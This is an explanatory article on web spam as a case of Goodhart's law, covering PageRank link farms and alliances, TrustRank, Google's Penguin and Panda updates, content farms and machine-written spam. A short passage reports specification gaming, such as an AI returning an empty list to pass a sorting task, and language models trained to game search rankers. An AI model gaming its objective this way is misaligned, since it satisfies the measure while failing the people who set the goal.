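# Search engine spam and PageRank link farms as a case of Goodhart's law

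## How PageRank scores a page and what Goodhart's law predicts

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, devised PageRank in the late 1990s to score web pages by the links that point to them. A page scores high if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do. Web spam is pages or links that someone makes mainly to gain a higher rank than their value to readers would earn. Publishers already made web spam for earlier search engines, and when Google began to count links, they made links to raise their rank. The episode is a common illustration of Goodhart's law, which concerns proxies, the measurable things people use in place of goals that are hard to measure. Under the law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or programs optimize for it.

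Search engine optimization (SEO) covers any change to pages or links that helps a site rank higher, and only some of it is spam. Castillo and Davison (2010), in *Adversarial Web Search*, call the boundary fuzzy. They report one test from a 2001 taxonomy, under which a technique is not spam if a publisher would still use it if search engines did not exist, or if a search engine has permitted it in writing. Much ordinary SEO passes only on the second condition. Good sites sometimes spam too. Castillo and Davison's examples include BMW's German site, which Google temporarily removed from its index in 2006.

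### Search by text

Search engines of the mid-1990s, such as AltaVista (launched in 1995), mostly matched the words in a query to the words on web pages. An engine kept an index of the pages containing each word and ranked those pages by how often the word appeared and where, with headings counting for more than paragraphs. All of this evidence came from the page itself, so the person who wanted visitors controlled the evidence used to rank it.

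A textbook chapter, *Link Analysis*, shows how little skill the trick took. A shirt seller who wants traffic, whatever people are searching for, adds the word "movie" to his page a few thousand times. He puts it in the background color so that visitors don't see it, and the search engine ranks his page as an important one about movies. If that fails, he searches for "movie", copies the text of the top result, and hides that in his page instead.

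Search companies kept their ranking methods secret, so some of what we know about them is inferred. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, infer that the engines must have relied largely on text, because the favorite SEO tactics of the 1990s were stuffing pages with keywords and hiding text. Brin and Page's account in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) is consistent with this. They described companies that specialized in manipulating search engines for profit, and noted that people abused any text a visitor could not see. They also reported that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own search page among the top ten results for its own name.

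Links looked harder to manipulate than a page's own text because other people wrote them. The shirt seller controls every word on his own page, but he cannot easily get a film critic to link to it. Brin and Page borrowed the idea from academic citation counting, reasoning that somebody who links to a page has usually found it worth reading. They also used the words of the link as a description of the page it led to, so the page's owner did not control that description.

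PageRank weighs each link by the score of the page it comes from, so a link from a page that nobody links to adds very little. If PageRank only counted links, the shirt seller could raise his shop's score by creating a million pages that link to it, as *Link Analysis* points out.

### The random surfer

PageRank is usually defined in terms of someone who surfs the web at random. At each page, the surfer follows a randomly chosen link with probability c and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. Brin and Page usually set c, the damping factor, to 0.85.

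In the notation of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, this becomes one equation for all pages at once:

p = cT′p + (1−c)/N

Here N is the number of pages on the web and p is the list of their scores, one number per page. T is a table with a row and a column for every page. Its entry for row i and column j is 1/out(i) if page i links to page j, where out(i) is the number of links on page i, and 0 if it does not. The prime on T′ means that rows and columns change places, so that T′p adds up, for each page, what it receives from the pages linking to it. The last term goes to every page equally. For a single page i, then:

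p(i) = c × [the sum of p(j)/out(j) over all pages j that link to i] + (1−c)/N

The definition is circular, since each score depends on others, but a computer can start with equal scores and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. *Link Analysis* puts the number of rounds needed for the whole web at 50 to 75.

A four-page web from the same chapter illustrates how PageRank works. Page A links to B, C and D. B links to A and D, C links only to A, and D links to B and C. With c = 0.85, A scores about 0.325 and the other pages about 0.225 each. A scores highest because C passes its whole contribution to A, and B passes half of its own.

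A page with no incoming links still gets a small score. The sum in the formula is zero, which leaves (1−0.85)/N, or 0.15/N. That is 0.03 on a web of five pages, and about six billionths on the 24 million pages that Google's prototype had collected by 1998. The page passes on 85 percent of this score through its outgoing links, which its owner chooses.

The random jump keeps the surfer from getting stuck. Suppose C linked only to itself. A surfer who never jumped would eventually reach C and stay there, so C would end up with all the PageRank on the web. The jump also gives every page a small minimum score, even if no other page links to it.

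(Readers who look up Brin and Page's own version will find d in place of c, and a last term of 1−d without the division by N. That multiplies every score by N and leaves the order of the pages alone. Their remark that the scores sum to one fits the divided version.)

A page's PageRank does not depend on the search query. Google combined PageRank with text matching, so a page still had to contain the right words or attract links whose text contained them. PageRank was one of several ranking signals, which are measurable properties of a page or site that a search engine uses to order results.

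### What the inventors wrote about manipulation

Page and Brin, with Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, discussed cheating in the paper that set out the method, *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). They described personalized PageRank, which differs in where the surfer's jumps land, as "virtually immune to manipulation by commercial interests." People commonly misread this as a claim about PageRank in general.

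In the formula above, jumps land on all pages equally often. More generally, the last term is (1−c) × v(i), where v(i) is the share of jumps that land on page i. Ordinary PageRank sets v(i) to 1/N for every page. A personalized version sends all jumps to one page, or a small group of pages, that a particular user has chosen, so v(i) is zero for every other page. An unchosen page with no incoming links therefore scores zero, and so do a thousand unchosen pages whose only incoming links are from one another. To get any score, a spammer needs a link from a page that the surfer can reach from a chosen page. In their other 1998 paper, Brin and Page also tied resistance to deliberate deception to this variant.

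Sites could still raise their rank by buying links on important sites. The four authors expected the cost to limit this. That seems to me the weaker part of their case, or at least the part that depends most on circumstances, because a shop that earns more from a high rank than it pays for the link has no reason to stop.

The same passage discusses a compromise in which jumps go to the front page of every web server. It warns that someone could set up a large number of servers, all pointing at one site. With S servers on the web, each front page would get a starting score of (1−c)/S, whoever owned it. By the same reasoning, ordinary PageRank is even more exposed, because it gives every page a starting score, and a page is cheaper to make than a server.

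Later measurement supports the warning. Castillo and Davison cite a study in which Eiron and colleagues ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 had got there through link manipulation.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The version most people know is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (both quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

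Goodhart's wording suits this case better than Strathern's because it starts from an observed regularity. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Links, for example, were decent evidence of quality in 1997, when authors had little to gain from a link except a better page for their readers. Google's success changed what a link was worth, and therefore people's reasons for making one. The law predicts that links should then become weaker evidence of quality.

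Goodhart's law does not give a mechanism. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. They use "regulator" to mean whoever relies on the proxy.

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest. A school that admits the top scorers on one exam will find that, on average, they do a little worse on the next.
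- Extremal: the proxy works in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a rule relating its readings to storm damage breaks down in a hurricane.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection. A planner picks a site for windmills from wind measurements, builds a great many there, and the windmills slow the wind.
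- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, breaks the connection. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Enron, the American energy company. Electricity markets set prices by a known formula, and an owner who planned the maintenance of plants and power lines with that formula in mind could move prices in its own favor, legally.

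These kinds of Goodhart effect can occur together. PageRank would suffer from the regressional kind even on a web without spammers, since some pages collect links through fame or luck. But spam requires a publisher whose goals differ from those of the search engine's operator, so Deepak P and colleagues class the keyword stuffing of the 1990s as adversarial Goodhart. They add that any other proxy for relevance would also be open to Goodhart effects, though perhaps less so than text was.

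El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a partial answer to how much damage to expect. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and ask how well M tracks G among only the top scorers. If the errors follow a bell curve, this correlation fades very slowly as selection gets stricter, so the measure stays useful for a long time. If very large errors are more common than under a bell curve, the correlation can fall to zero, at which point pushing the measure higher gains nothing, or even turn negative, at which point it does harm. As a rule of thumb for these bad cases, they suggest that a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal is not safe for picking fewer than the top 14 percent, and that picking the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

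Search is far more selective than that. Brin and Page thought a query might match tens of thousands of slightly relevant documents, while people would look only at the first few tens of results. The calculation also mostly assumes that errors are unrelated to the goal, which makes the measure look more reliable than it is when publishers deliberately create large errors.

AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for a closely related failure, in which an AI system satisfies its stated objective without achieving what its designers intended. In one example that Manheim takes from Victoria Krakovna's list, a program that had to produce a sorted list returned an empty one, which is technically sorted because it has no items out of order. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats such cases as manifestations of Goodhart's law, and AI researchers cite search spam as a precedent for them.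 In *CHASE* (2026), for example, Gao, Su and colleagues discuss the manipulation of search engines alongside AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward.

Gao and colleagues also simulated the process. One language model ranked 5 to 10 documents for each of 20 queries in each of six subject areas. A statistical test then picked out the five features, such as length or the density of citations, that best distinguished the top tenth. A second model rewrote a random share of the lower-ranked documents to match those features, and the cycle repeated. A third model judged quality independently. After 20 rounds, the correlation between a document's resemblance to the top-ranked documents and its quality had fallen in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. When the researchers instead rewrote documents toward randomly chosen features, which they tried in three of the areas, the correlation fell much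 less or not at all, so rewriting alone does not explain the decline.

The drop is modest. The correlation stayed above zero everywhere, and average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in one. But unlike a spammer, the rewriting model was instructed to preserve factual claims and invent nothing.

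## Link farms and Google's measures against them

A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise the PageRank of one or more target pages by linking to them. PageRank gives every page a small score, so a spammer can make thousands of pages and link them all to the one he wants to promote. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out how a spammer should arrange the links and how much he would gain. They did not think this would help spammers much, since in their experience spammers already used all of the techniques they described.

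### The best possible farm

Suppose a spammer has one target page and k other pages, the boosting pages, and controls every link on them. The cost of domain names, hosting and his own time limits k. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that the target's score is highest under these conditions:

- Every boosting page links to the target and to nothing else.
- The target links back to one or more boosting pages and to nothing else.
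- Any links the spammer has obtained from outside the farm lead to the target.

The score itself takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the target's score and b the score of each boosting page, and suppose there are no links from outside. If the target links to all k boosting pages, each of them receives an equal part of what the target passes on, plus its share of the random jumps:

b = cp/k + (1−c)/N

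The target receives c × b from each of the k boosting pages, plus its own share of the jumps:

p = ckb + (1−c)/N

Putting the expression for b into the equation for p gives p = c²p + (1−c)(ck+1)/N, which simplifies to

p = (ck+1)/((1+c)N)

With c = 0.85, the target scores about 46.5/N with 100 boosting pages and 460/N with 1,000. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/N, and the average over the whole web is at most 1/N. A hundred boosting pages, even if nobody has ever read them, therefore raise the target's score to about 310 times what it would be alone.

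Much of the target's score comes from its links back to the boosting pages. These links pass the target's score to pages that nobody needs to find, but each of those pages has only one link, which takes the surfer back to the target. These return visits multiply the target's score by 1/(1−c²), or about 3.6. Without them, the farm of 100 would give its target only 12.9/N.

Each extra boosting page adds about 0.46/N to the target page's PageRank, whether it is the tenth or the ten-thousandth, so raising PageRank takes roughly as much work as making the extra pages.

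Links from outside a farm can raise the target's score far more than the farm's own boosting pages do. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call these hijacked links, and mention web directories and unmoderated bulletin boards as places to get them. If a page scores 100/N and has ten links on it, their formula implies that one of those links raises the target's score as much as 67 boosting pages. A spammer with some money may do better to buy that link than to build a bigger farm.

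### Alliances between farms

Suppose two spammers have farms of 100 boosting pages each. They link their targets to each other and delete the links back to the boosting pages. Each target's PageRank rises from 46.5/N to 86/N, although neither spammer has added any pages.

The two farms' 202 pages have a total PageRank of 202/N both before and after their targets are linked. In the separate farms, the surfer alternates between the target and the boosting pages, so each boosting page has about 0.55/N. Once the targets link only to each other, a surfer who reaches one moves back and forth between them and visits a boosting page only after a random jump. Each boosting page's PageRank falls to the minimum of 0.15/N, and the targets gain what the boosting pages lose. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call this better "housekeeping".

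Other ways of joining two farms are less useful. If every boosting page links to both targets, each target gets the average of the two original scores, so the owner of the larger farm loses as much as the owner of the smaller one gains.

In bigger alliances the owners' interests can conflict. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculated the scores for ten farms with 1,000 to 10,000 boosting pages each. When all the targets link to each other, every farm gains, and the smallest gains most. When the targets form a ring, each linking only to the next, the largest farm scores less than it would alone, which gives its owner a reason to leave or charge the others for staying. Members also have reason to turn away small newcomers. For example, two farms with 20 and 10 boosting pages benefit from a third only if it has at least 16.

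These calculations cover ideal farms and include no data on how often spammers bargained this way. The two researchers do report that such collaborations existed, some for mutual benefit and some between a client and a paid service provider.

### Finding farms by their structure

The most effective link farm has a conspicuous structure, and a program that generates thousands of pages tends to give them all the same number of links. Across the web, most link counts follow a smooth distribution, with the number of pages falling as the number of links rises. Fetterly and colleagues, whose work Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina summarize, looked for places where far more pages than expected had exactly the same number of incoming or outgoing links. The vast majority of these pages were spam from large farms.

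Spammers can avoid this test by making the farm irregular. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected them to accept a somewhat lower score in return, and thought that the more sophisticated, higher-ranking spammers typically used irregular farms. The loss can be small. For example, if two boosting pages link to a third, and only the third links to the target, the three together raise the target's score as much as 2.7 ordinary boosting pages would, a loss of one tenth.

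A better way to detect link farms is to examine where a page's score comes from. A farm depends on random jumps to its own pages, so Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and two colleagues computed PageRank a second time with jumps only to pages known to be good. A page's relative "spam mass" is the share of its original score that it loses in the second computation, or (p − p̃)/p, where p is the original score and p̃ is the score with restricted jumps.

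A farm with no outside links has a p̃ of zero and a spam mass of 100 percent, however the spammer arranges the pages. If the 100-page farm gets the outside link described above, from a good page that keeps its full score in the second calculation, the target's score rises to about 77/N. Of that, 46.5/N would disappear, so the target's spam mass is only 60 percent. A target that gets most of its score from outside can escape detection.

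The researchers tested the method on the August 2003 index of the search engine AltaVista. It flagged 25,000 of 31 million sites, less than a tenth of one percent. About 95 percent of the flagged sites were targets of very large farms, so there were few false alarms, but this figure does not measure how many farms the method missed.

### TrustRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen had already used the same 2003 index to test a more general defense in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. It is the personalized PageRank of 1998, except that everyone shares one list of starting points, a small set of sites that a person has checked. Trust fades with every link, so a site many links away from the checked ones gets little.

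Spam also complicated the choice of starting points. The researchers wanted sites from which a surfer could reach much of the web, so they ran PageRank with every link reversed and took the top 25,000. Many spam sites also ranked high on this list, because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a large catalog of links. The researchers therefore dropped every site that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They examined the first 1,250 by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable institution or company.

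"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" compared the two rankings by sorting sites by PageRank into 20 groups, each holding 5 percent of the total score, and sampling 50 sites from each. It then sorted the sites by TrustRank into groups of the same sizes. The second PageRank group contained only 665 sites, all near the top of the web, yet almost 20 percent of its usable sample sites were spam. The five highest TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. The first author judged the sites himself, after watching professional spam hunters at work, which leaves some room for bias, but the difference between the two rankings is large.

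The method has two weaknesses. Spammers can trick good sites into linking to them, either by posting links on message boards or by offering something useful, such as copies of software manuals, on pages with hidden links to spam. Also, a good site gets no trust if no chain of links leads to it from a trusted site. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they could not receive trust from other sites.

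A low TrustRank score often means only that a site is obscure, which matters more for catching spam than for ordering search results. In *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection*, Fercoq (2012) tested TrustRank as a detector on a standard collection of British websites. At a threshold that caught 80 percent of the spam, only 30 percent of the pages it flagged were spam. The figure was 87 percent for his own method, MaxRank, which starts from known spam pages as well as trusted ones.

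### The J.C. Penney case

All of this research concerns farms whose pages the spammer owns. In the best-known scandal over paid links, somebody paid for links on other people's sites. *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (Segal, 2011), a *New York Times* article, described how the American department store J.C. Penney had come to rank at or near the top of Google for searches as general as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs".

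Doug Pierce, a search specialist who studied the links for The New York Times, found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "evening dresses" or "little black dress" linked to JC Penney's site. The company denied authorizing or knowing about the links, according to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney's Google search secrets* (2011).

Google had caught Penney's site breaking its rules three times before, but still missed this campaign for three to four months. Segal reported that Penney's average position across 59 searches fell from 1.3 to 4 after a change to Google's algorithm, and then to 52 after Google's staff acted against the site by hand.

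Google's staff caused most of Penney's fall in the rankings from 1.3 to 52, after a newspaper alerted them to the links, and the algorithm contributed little. The size of the fall doesn't show how much the paid links had helped, because a manual penalty can put a site well below the rank it would have held without them. Penney was a large retailer with many legitimate reasons to rank well for "dresses".

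### Nofollow, Penguin and the disavow tool

Since 2005, Google has let site owners add a "nofollow" tag to links they don't want search engines to count. A blog can use the tag to accept comments without passing PageRank to the sites that commenters advertise. Google also wants the tag on paid links, but this depends on site owners' cooperation, and those who sell links for their effect on rank have an incentive to leave it off.

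In April 2012 Google automated more of its punishment of web spam with a change that became known as Penguin. Matt Cutts, the engineer who led Google's work against spam, announced it in *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012). The change would lower the rankings of sites that Google believed were violating its guidelines, for instance by stuffing pages with keywords or taking part in link schemes. Cutts expected an ordinary user to notice a difference in about 3.1 percent of English queries and 5 percent of Polish ones, where there was more spam. He did not disclose which signals the change used, to avoid helping people game them.

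Penguin 2.0 followed in May 2013 and noticeably affected about 2.3 percent of queries in American English, according to *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (Cutts, 2013). Cutts did not explain whether the update demoted sites or only ignored their bad links.

If Google ignores a bad link, the site falls to where it would have ranked without the link, but if Google demotes the site, it falls further. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade blog, gave the example of a site that might drop one page in the results when its links stop counting and ten pages when Google demotes it.

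The first Penguin clearly demoted sites, and the second very probably did. When the next major version came out in 2016, Google's Gary Illyes contrasted it with its predecessors: "Traditionally, webspam algorithms demoted whole sites." The SEO consultant Marie Haynes describes the older Penguin as having two components, one of which already devalued links, so it may well have both demoted sites and devalued links.

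Publishers can also manipulate Google's penalty for spam to sabotage competitors. If bad links lower a site's rank, a shop can buy some and point them at a rival's site, a tactic known in the trade as negative SEO. Google can see that a link is bad but often cannot see who paid for it, as Penney's denial illustrates. Readers complained about negative SEO in the comments on Cutts's announcement of Penguin 2.0.

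Google responded in October 2012 with the disavow tool, which lets a site owner list links for Google to disregard. The tool shows that bad links could hurt a site, but it is weak evidence that rivals were doing the damage, because owners who had bought links themselves and could not get them taken down needed it just as much. A columnist in Search Engine Land's *A Penguin's Tale* nevertheless took it as proof that negative SEO worked, since nobody would need the tool if bad links could do no harm. Illyes asked for examples in 2016 and had still not seen one, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Not Concerned With Negative SEO With New Penguin 4.0* (2016). It is hard to know how common successful attacks were.

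In *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm*, Illyes (2016) announced that Penguin would now devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of a whole site, and that it would update continuously. Earlier versions had refreshed their list of affected sites only from time to time, so an owner who cleaned up a site had to wait for the next refresh to recover. In an exchange quoted in Schwartz's *Google Penguin doesn’t penalize for bad links*, Illyes added that there was now less need to disavow links because of Penguin, though Google's staff could still take harsher action against systematic spammers.

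Ignoring bad links protects the victims of sabotage, but it also makes cheating safer. A publisher who buys links that Google detects loses the purchase price and little else, unless a person at Google intervenes. Within three weeks of the announcement, Search Engine Roundtable reported that SEO practitioners were talking about buying more links to see what they could get away with. Illyes replied that Google was prepared for this. As long as Google cannot tell who placed a link, any penalty strong enough to deter buyers also lets a publisher harm a competitor by buying bad links to the competitor's site.

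### What PageRank does now

In February 2025 the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim explained parts of the ranking system to James Allan, a computer scientist who served as Google's expert witness in the US government's antitrust case against the company. Notes of the conversation, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), describe PageRank as a single signal "relating to distance from a known good source" and an input to a quality score.

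A score based on distance from good sources is much closer to TrustRank than to the score Page and Brin published. The notes contain no formula and no reference to TrustRank, so the resemblance may not go beyond the general idea. But if the score does depend on that distance, a farm gains nothing from its own pages, as under personalized PageRank, and links from trusted sites become more valuable to buy.

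Google also uses far more signals alongside PageRank than it used to. Another Google engineer, Pandu Nayak, said it had more than 100 raw signals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). He said that Google drops signals that stop working as the internet changes, and that PageRank is one of the original signals still in use. Kim said engineers design almost all the signals by hand so that they know what to fix when something breaks.

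PageRank's current importance is less clear. PPC Land reported that the court's September 2025 opinion called it a key quality signal but also cited Allan's testimony that "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself". Some search marketers asked whether "most" meant the number of factors or their weight. Either way, Google, like the search engines of the 1990s, now takes much of its evidence of quality from the page itself, which the publisher controls.

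## Content farms, Panda and machine-written pages

A content farm is a publisher that mass-produces cheap articles chosen to match popular searches. Demand Media was the best known around 2010. Its articles were original and covered subjects people had searched for, so they could rank well without hidden text or bought links.

### Choosing topics by their advertising value

Demand Media used a program to find popular search terms and match them with keywords that advertisers were paying for, according to WNYC Studios' *News Ex Machina*. The company then estimated how much an article would earn before anyone wrote it, the journalism institute Poynter reported. People turned the keywords into headlines for 8 cents each, and the company put out 4,000 articles and videos a day, by the count in Computerwoche's *This blog has not been brought to you by an algorithm*.

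Demand's Byron Reese told *Wired*, in an interview quoted in Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?*, that the company's most valuable topic was "Where can I donate a car in Dallas?" Advertisers paid $15 or $20 per click for the phrase "donate a car", and Reese said that 17 percent of people click on an ad when they see the word "car". On those figures, a thousand readers would bring in $2,550 to $3,400 in advertising, to be split between the publisher and the ad seller. Few other pages competed for the search, and the article would keep its value for a long time.

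The article earned this money if it ranked well and readers clicked on the ads. Telling them where to donate the car mattered much less. A reader who still didn't know might even have been more likely to click an ad.

Google's video site, YouTube, invited Demand Media to split advertising revenue and encouraged the company to make as many videos as possible, according to an account quoted by Tancock (2009). Advertisers wanted to avoid swearing and stolen footage, and Demand's editors had already screened for both.

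Other firms copied the method, and some had used it earlier. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) notes that About.com and Weblogs Inc. had both based articles on popular search terms. The newer companies all assumed that online articles are profitable only at a massive scale.

The Google engineer Amit Singhal told Steven Levy of *Wired*, in an interview excerpted in McGee's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update*, that Google had started crawling the web much faster, so its index took in more pages, good and bad. Google's spam filters were built for "random gibberish", but the new problem pages looked more like written prose with "shallow" content.

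### How Google trained Panda

In February 2011 Google began demoting low-quality sites with a change its engineers called Panda. It noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries in the United States, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). That is almost four times the share of English queries that Google reported for Penguin, its 2012 change against link schemes. In August 2011 Google extended Panda to most other languages, where it typically affected 6 to 9 percent of queries, according to Singhal's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

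Singhal and Matt Cutts explained to Levy how they had built it:

1. Google sent pages to outside raters, who were not its employees.
2. The raters answered questions about each site, such as whether they would trust it with their credit card, or give their children medicine it prescribed.
3. From the answers, engineers worked out a definition of low quality.
4. They looked for measurable signals that reproduced those judgments, and trained a quality classifier on them. Singhal compared this to plotting every site as a point in a space with many dimensions, and finding a plane that leaves most of the bad sites on one side.

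Raters can examine only a small number of sites, while a classifier can score the whole web. But the classifier doesn't measure trust. It measures things that went along with trust on the sites the raters saw, and a publisher may be able to change those things without deserving any more of it. (Reward models, which AI developers train on human judgments, work on a similar principle.)

Google's one outside check on Panda came from a Chrome extension, released a week earlier, that let users block sites from their search results. Google had not used the blocking data to build Panda, but Panda acted against 84 percent of the several dozen domains that users had blocked most. The raters and the Chrome users evidently disliked many of the same sites. However, people who install a new blocking tool in its first week are not typical searchers, and the figure covers only the most-blocked sites, so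 it doesn't show how many good sites Panda demoted by mistake.

Suite101, which published articles by freelance writers, considered itself one of those mistakes. It had reportedly lost 94 percent of its search traffic. Cutts told Levy he was confident in what the algorithm had done to the site, but outsiders could not check because Google kept the signals secret. Singhal justified the secrecy by saying that people would game any algorithm Google published.

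### Learning a secret ranking from its results

Publishers can study a ranking without seeing the algorithm behind it. To measure how much this helps them, researchers at the Technion in Israel have used competitions in which people or language models edit short documents to try to rank first.

The first competition, described in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017), was between students on a course. It had 31 queries, with five or six students competing on each, according to *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025). After each round, the students saw the ranking and could revise their documents for the next. They did not know that the ranker was LambdaMART, a machine-learned system, or which features it used.

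The students gradually made their documents more similar to earlier winners. Raifer and colleagues could predict with high accuracy which documents would rise to first place, using a few measures of how a document had changed and how similar it had become to a previous winner. Their predictor had no direct access to the ranking function either.

They also proved that copying winners is a sensible strategy under some assumptions. Suppose a ranker places documents lower the further they are from an ideal length. If a document of 100 words loses to one of 150, the ideal length must be above 100, so its author should lengthen it. The proof requires the ranker to have a single ideal value for each feature. LambdaMART doesn't work that way, but the students behaved as if it did.

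Language models can also be trained to write documents that rank higher. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, had copies of a small model compete on 450 queries for 30 rounds each. They recorded the highest- and lowest-ranked documents from every round and trained the model to write more like the highest-ranked ones and less like the lowest-ranked ones. Then they entered it in five-way contests on 50 new queries, where an agent would come first in 20 percent of rounds by chance. The best trained agent came first in 60 percent of rounds against untrained agents built on other models, and in 75 percent against untrained copies of its own model.

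The same model's win rate fell from 60 to 29 percent when the researchers trained it only on the ranker's preferences, without competitors. Agents built on three other models won only 24 to 34 percent of rounds against mixed opponents, so the best result is not typical. But some of the skill carries over to unfamiliar rankers. One agent won 44 to 58 percent of its rounds under three rankers it had not trained on, though another, trained on a different ranker, won only 27 to 29 percent. Keeping an algorithm secret or replacing it therefore gives a search engine only partial protection.

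Even so, the documents remained fairly good. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) compared contests among language models with one among students, and had people grade the winning documents on a scale up to 3. The models' documents scored 2.3 to 2.7, while the students' scored about 2.05 at first and 2.15 after seven rounds. In longer contests, the models' grades fell marginally, but the variety of their documents fell more. With one model, Gemma, only about half of the documents for a query were still distinct from one another by the end.

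The rules limited manipulation because the students had an incentive to write good documents and the models were instructed to stay close to the originals. Real publishers don't have these rules, and they can also produce many pages instead of improving one.

### Product reviews, 2022 to 2023

In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied the results of product searches, a commercially valuable kind of query. They ran 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage (which shows Google's results), and saved the top 20 results for each. They did this in August 2022 and then roughly every two weeks from late October until September 2023. As a baseline they used ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages by their text alone, on a collection of 200 million popular web pages.

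They then counted the pages with affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission when readers follow them to a shop.

| Source of pages | Share with affiliate links |
|---|---|
| Bing | 42% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% |
| ChatNoir | 18% |
| The whole collection | 2.35% |

(The paper's abstract puts affiliate marketing in the majority of all search results, which these shares do not support.)

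Google's share is about twelve times that of the whole collection, but much of the gap comes from the queries. People who search for "best headphones" want reviews, which often carry affiliate links. Only 7 percent of pages in the collection were reviews, compared with 54 percent of Google's results. ChatNoir answered the same queries, so its 18 percent share is a fairer comparison, though it also returned fewer reviews than Google.

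Bevendorff and colleagues sorted the most common sites in each engine's results by hand, because affiliate links alone don't make a page spam. Wirecutter, the *New York Times* review site, earns money from such links, and they class it as authentic. They judged 9 percent of the common sites to be spam for Google, 23 percent for Bing and 31 percent for DuckDuckGo. Google did no better on review farms, their term for sites that produce large numbers of low-effort product lists with some editorial content around them. These made up 15 or 16 percent of the common sites on all three engines. The two annotators disagreed most about how to separate review farms from magazines and from spam.

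Google released eleven substantial ranking updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished from Google's results immediately after an update or within two weeks, and affiliate pages then slowly recovered until the next update. Some spam sites had started as plausible review sites and later switched to showing copied Amazon search results. A site that does this can benefit for a while from the reputation of its earlier pages.

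Google's results nevertheless contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning. Bing started out worse but improved more. Its most link-heavy pages lost almost 70 percent of their affiliate links between February and August 2023. The average page used a less varied vocabulary over time on all three engines, which the researchers take as a sign of falling quality. That evidence is weaker, because longer texts repeat more words and the higher-ranked pages tended to be longer.

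### The rule against "scaled content abuse"

Language models removed most of the cost of writing. In late 2023 the marketer Jake Ward described how he had taken the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to write some 1,800 articles on the same subjects for a startup called Causal. He put the gain at 3.6 million visits. Causal's traffic fell from roughly 610,000 visits at the start of October to 190,000 by the middle of December, according to figures cited in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026).

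Google's rule at the time prohibited automatically generated content, and in April 2022 a Google spokesman, John Mueller, said this still included machine-learning text. In February 2023, ten weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Google said that it accepted AI text unless the main purpose was to manipulate rankings. In March 2024 it replaced the old rule with a policy against "scaled content abuse", which covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, "whether automation, humans or a combination are involved." A 2010 content farm with only human writers could fall under this policy.

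The new rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which Google cannot observe and has to infer from signs such as unoriginal text or one operation spread over several sites. Google has never published a number of pages that triggers the policy. Its machine-learning system, SpamBrain, demotes sites without notice, but when Google's staff impose a penalty, the publisher receives a written notice and can appeal.

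Google projected that its changes would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40 percent, and after the rollout it announced a reduction of 45 percent. Outsiders cannot reproduce either figure without Google's definition of low quality and its sample of searches.

### The spam updates of 2026

Google released four spam updates between March and September 2026. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* that the third, in August, applied worldwide and to all languages. The fourth began on September 24, 37 days after the third. Schwartz (2026) warned in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* that such updates can also hurt sites that do not spam.

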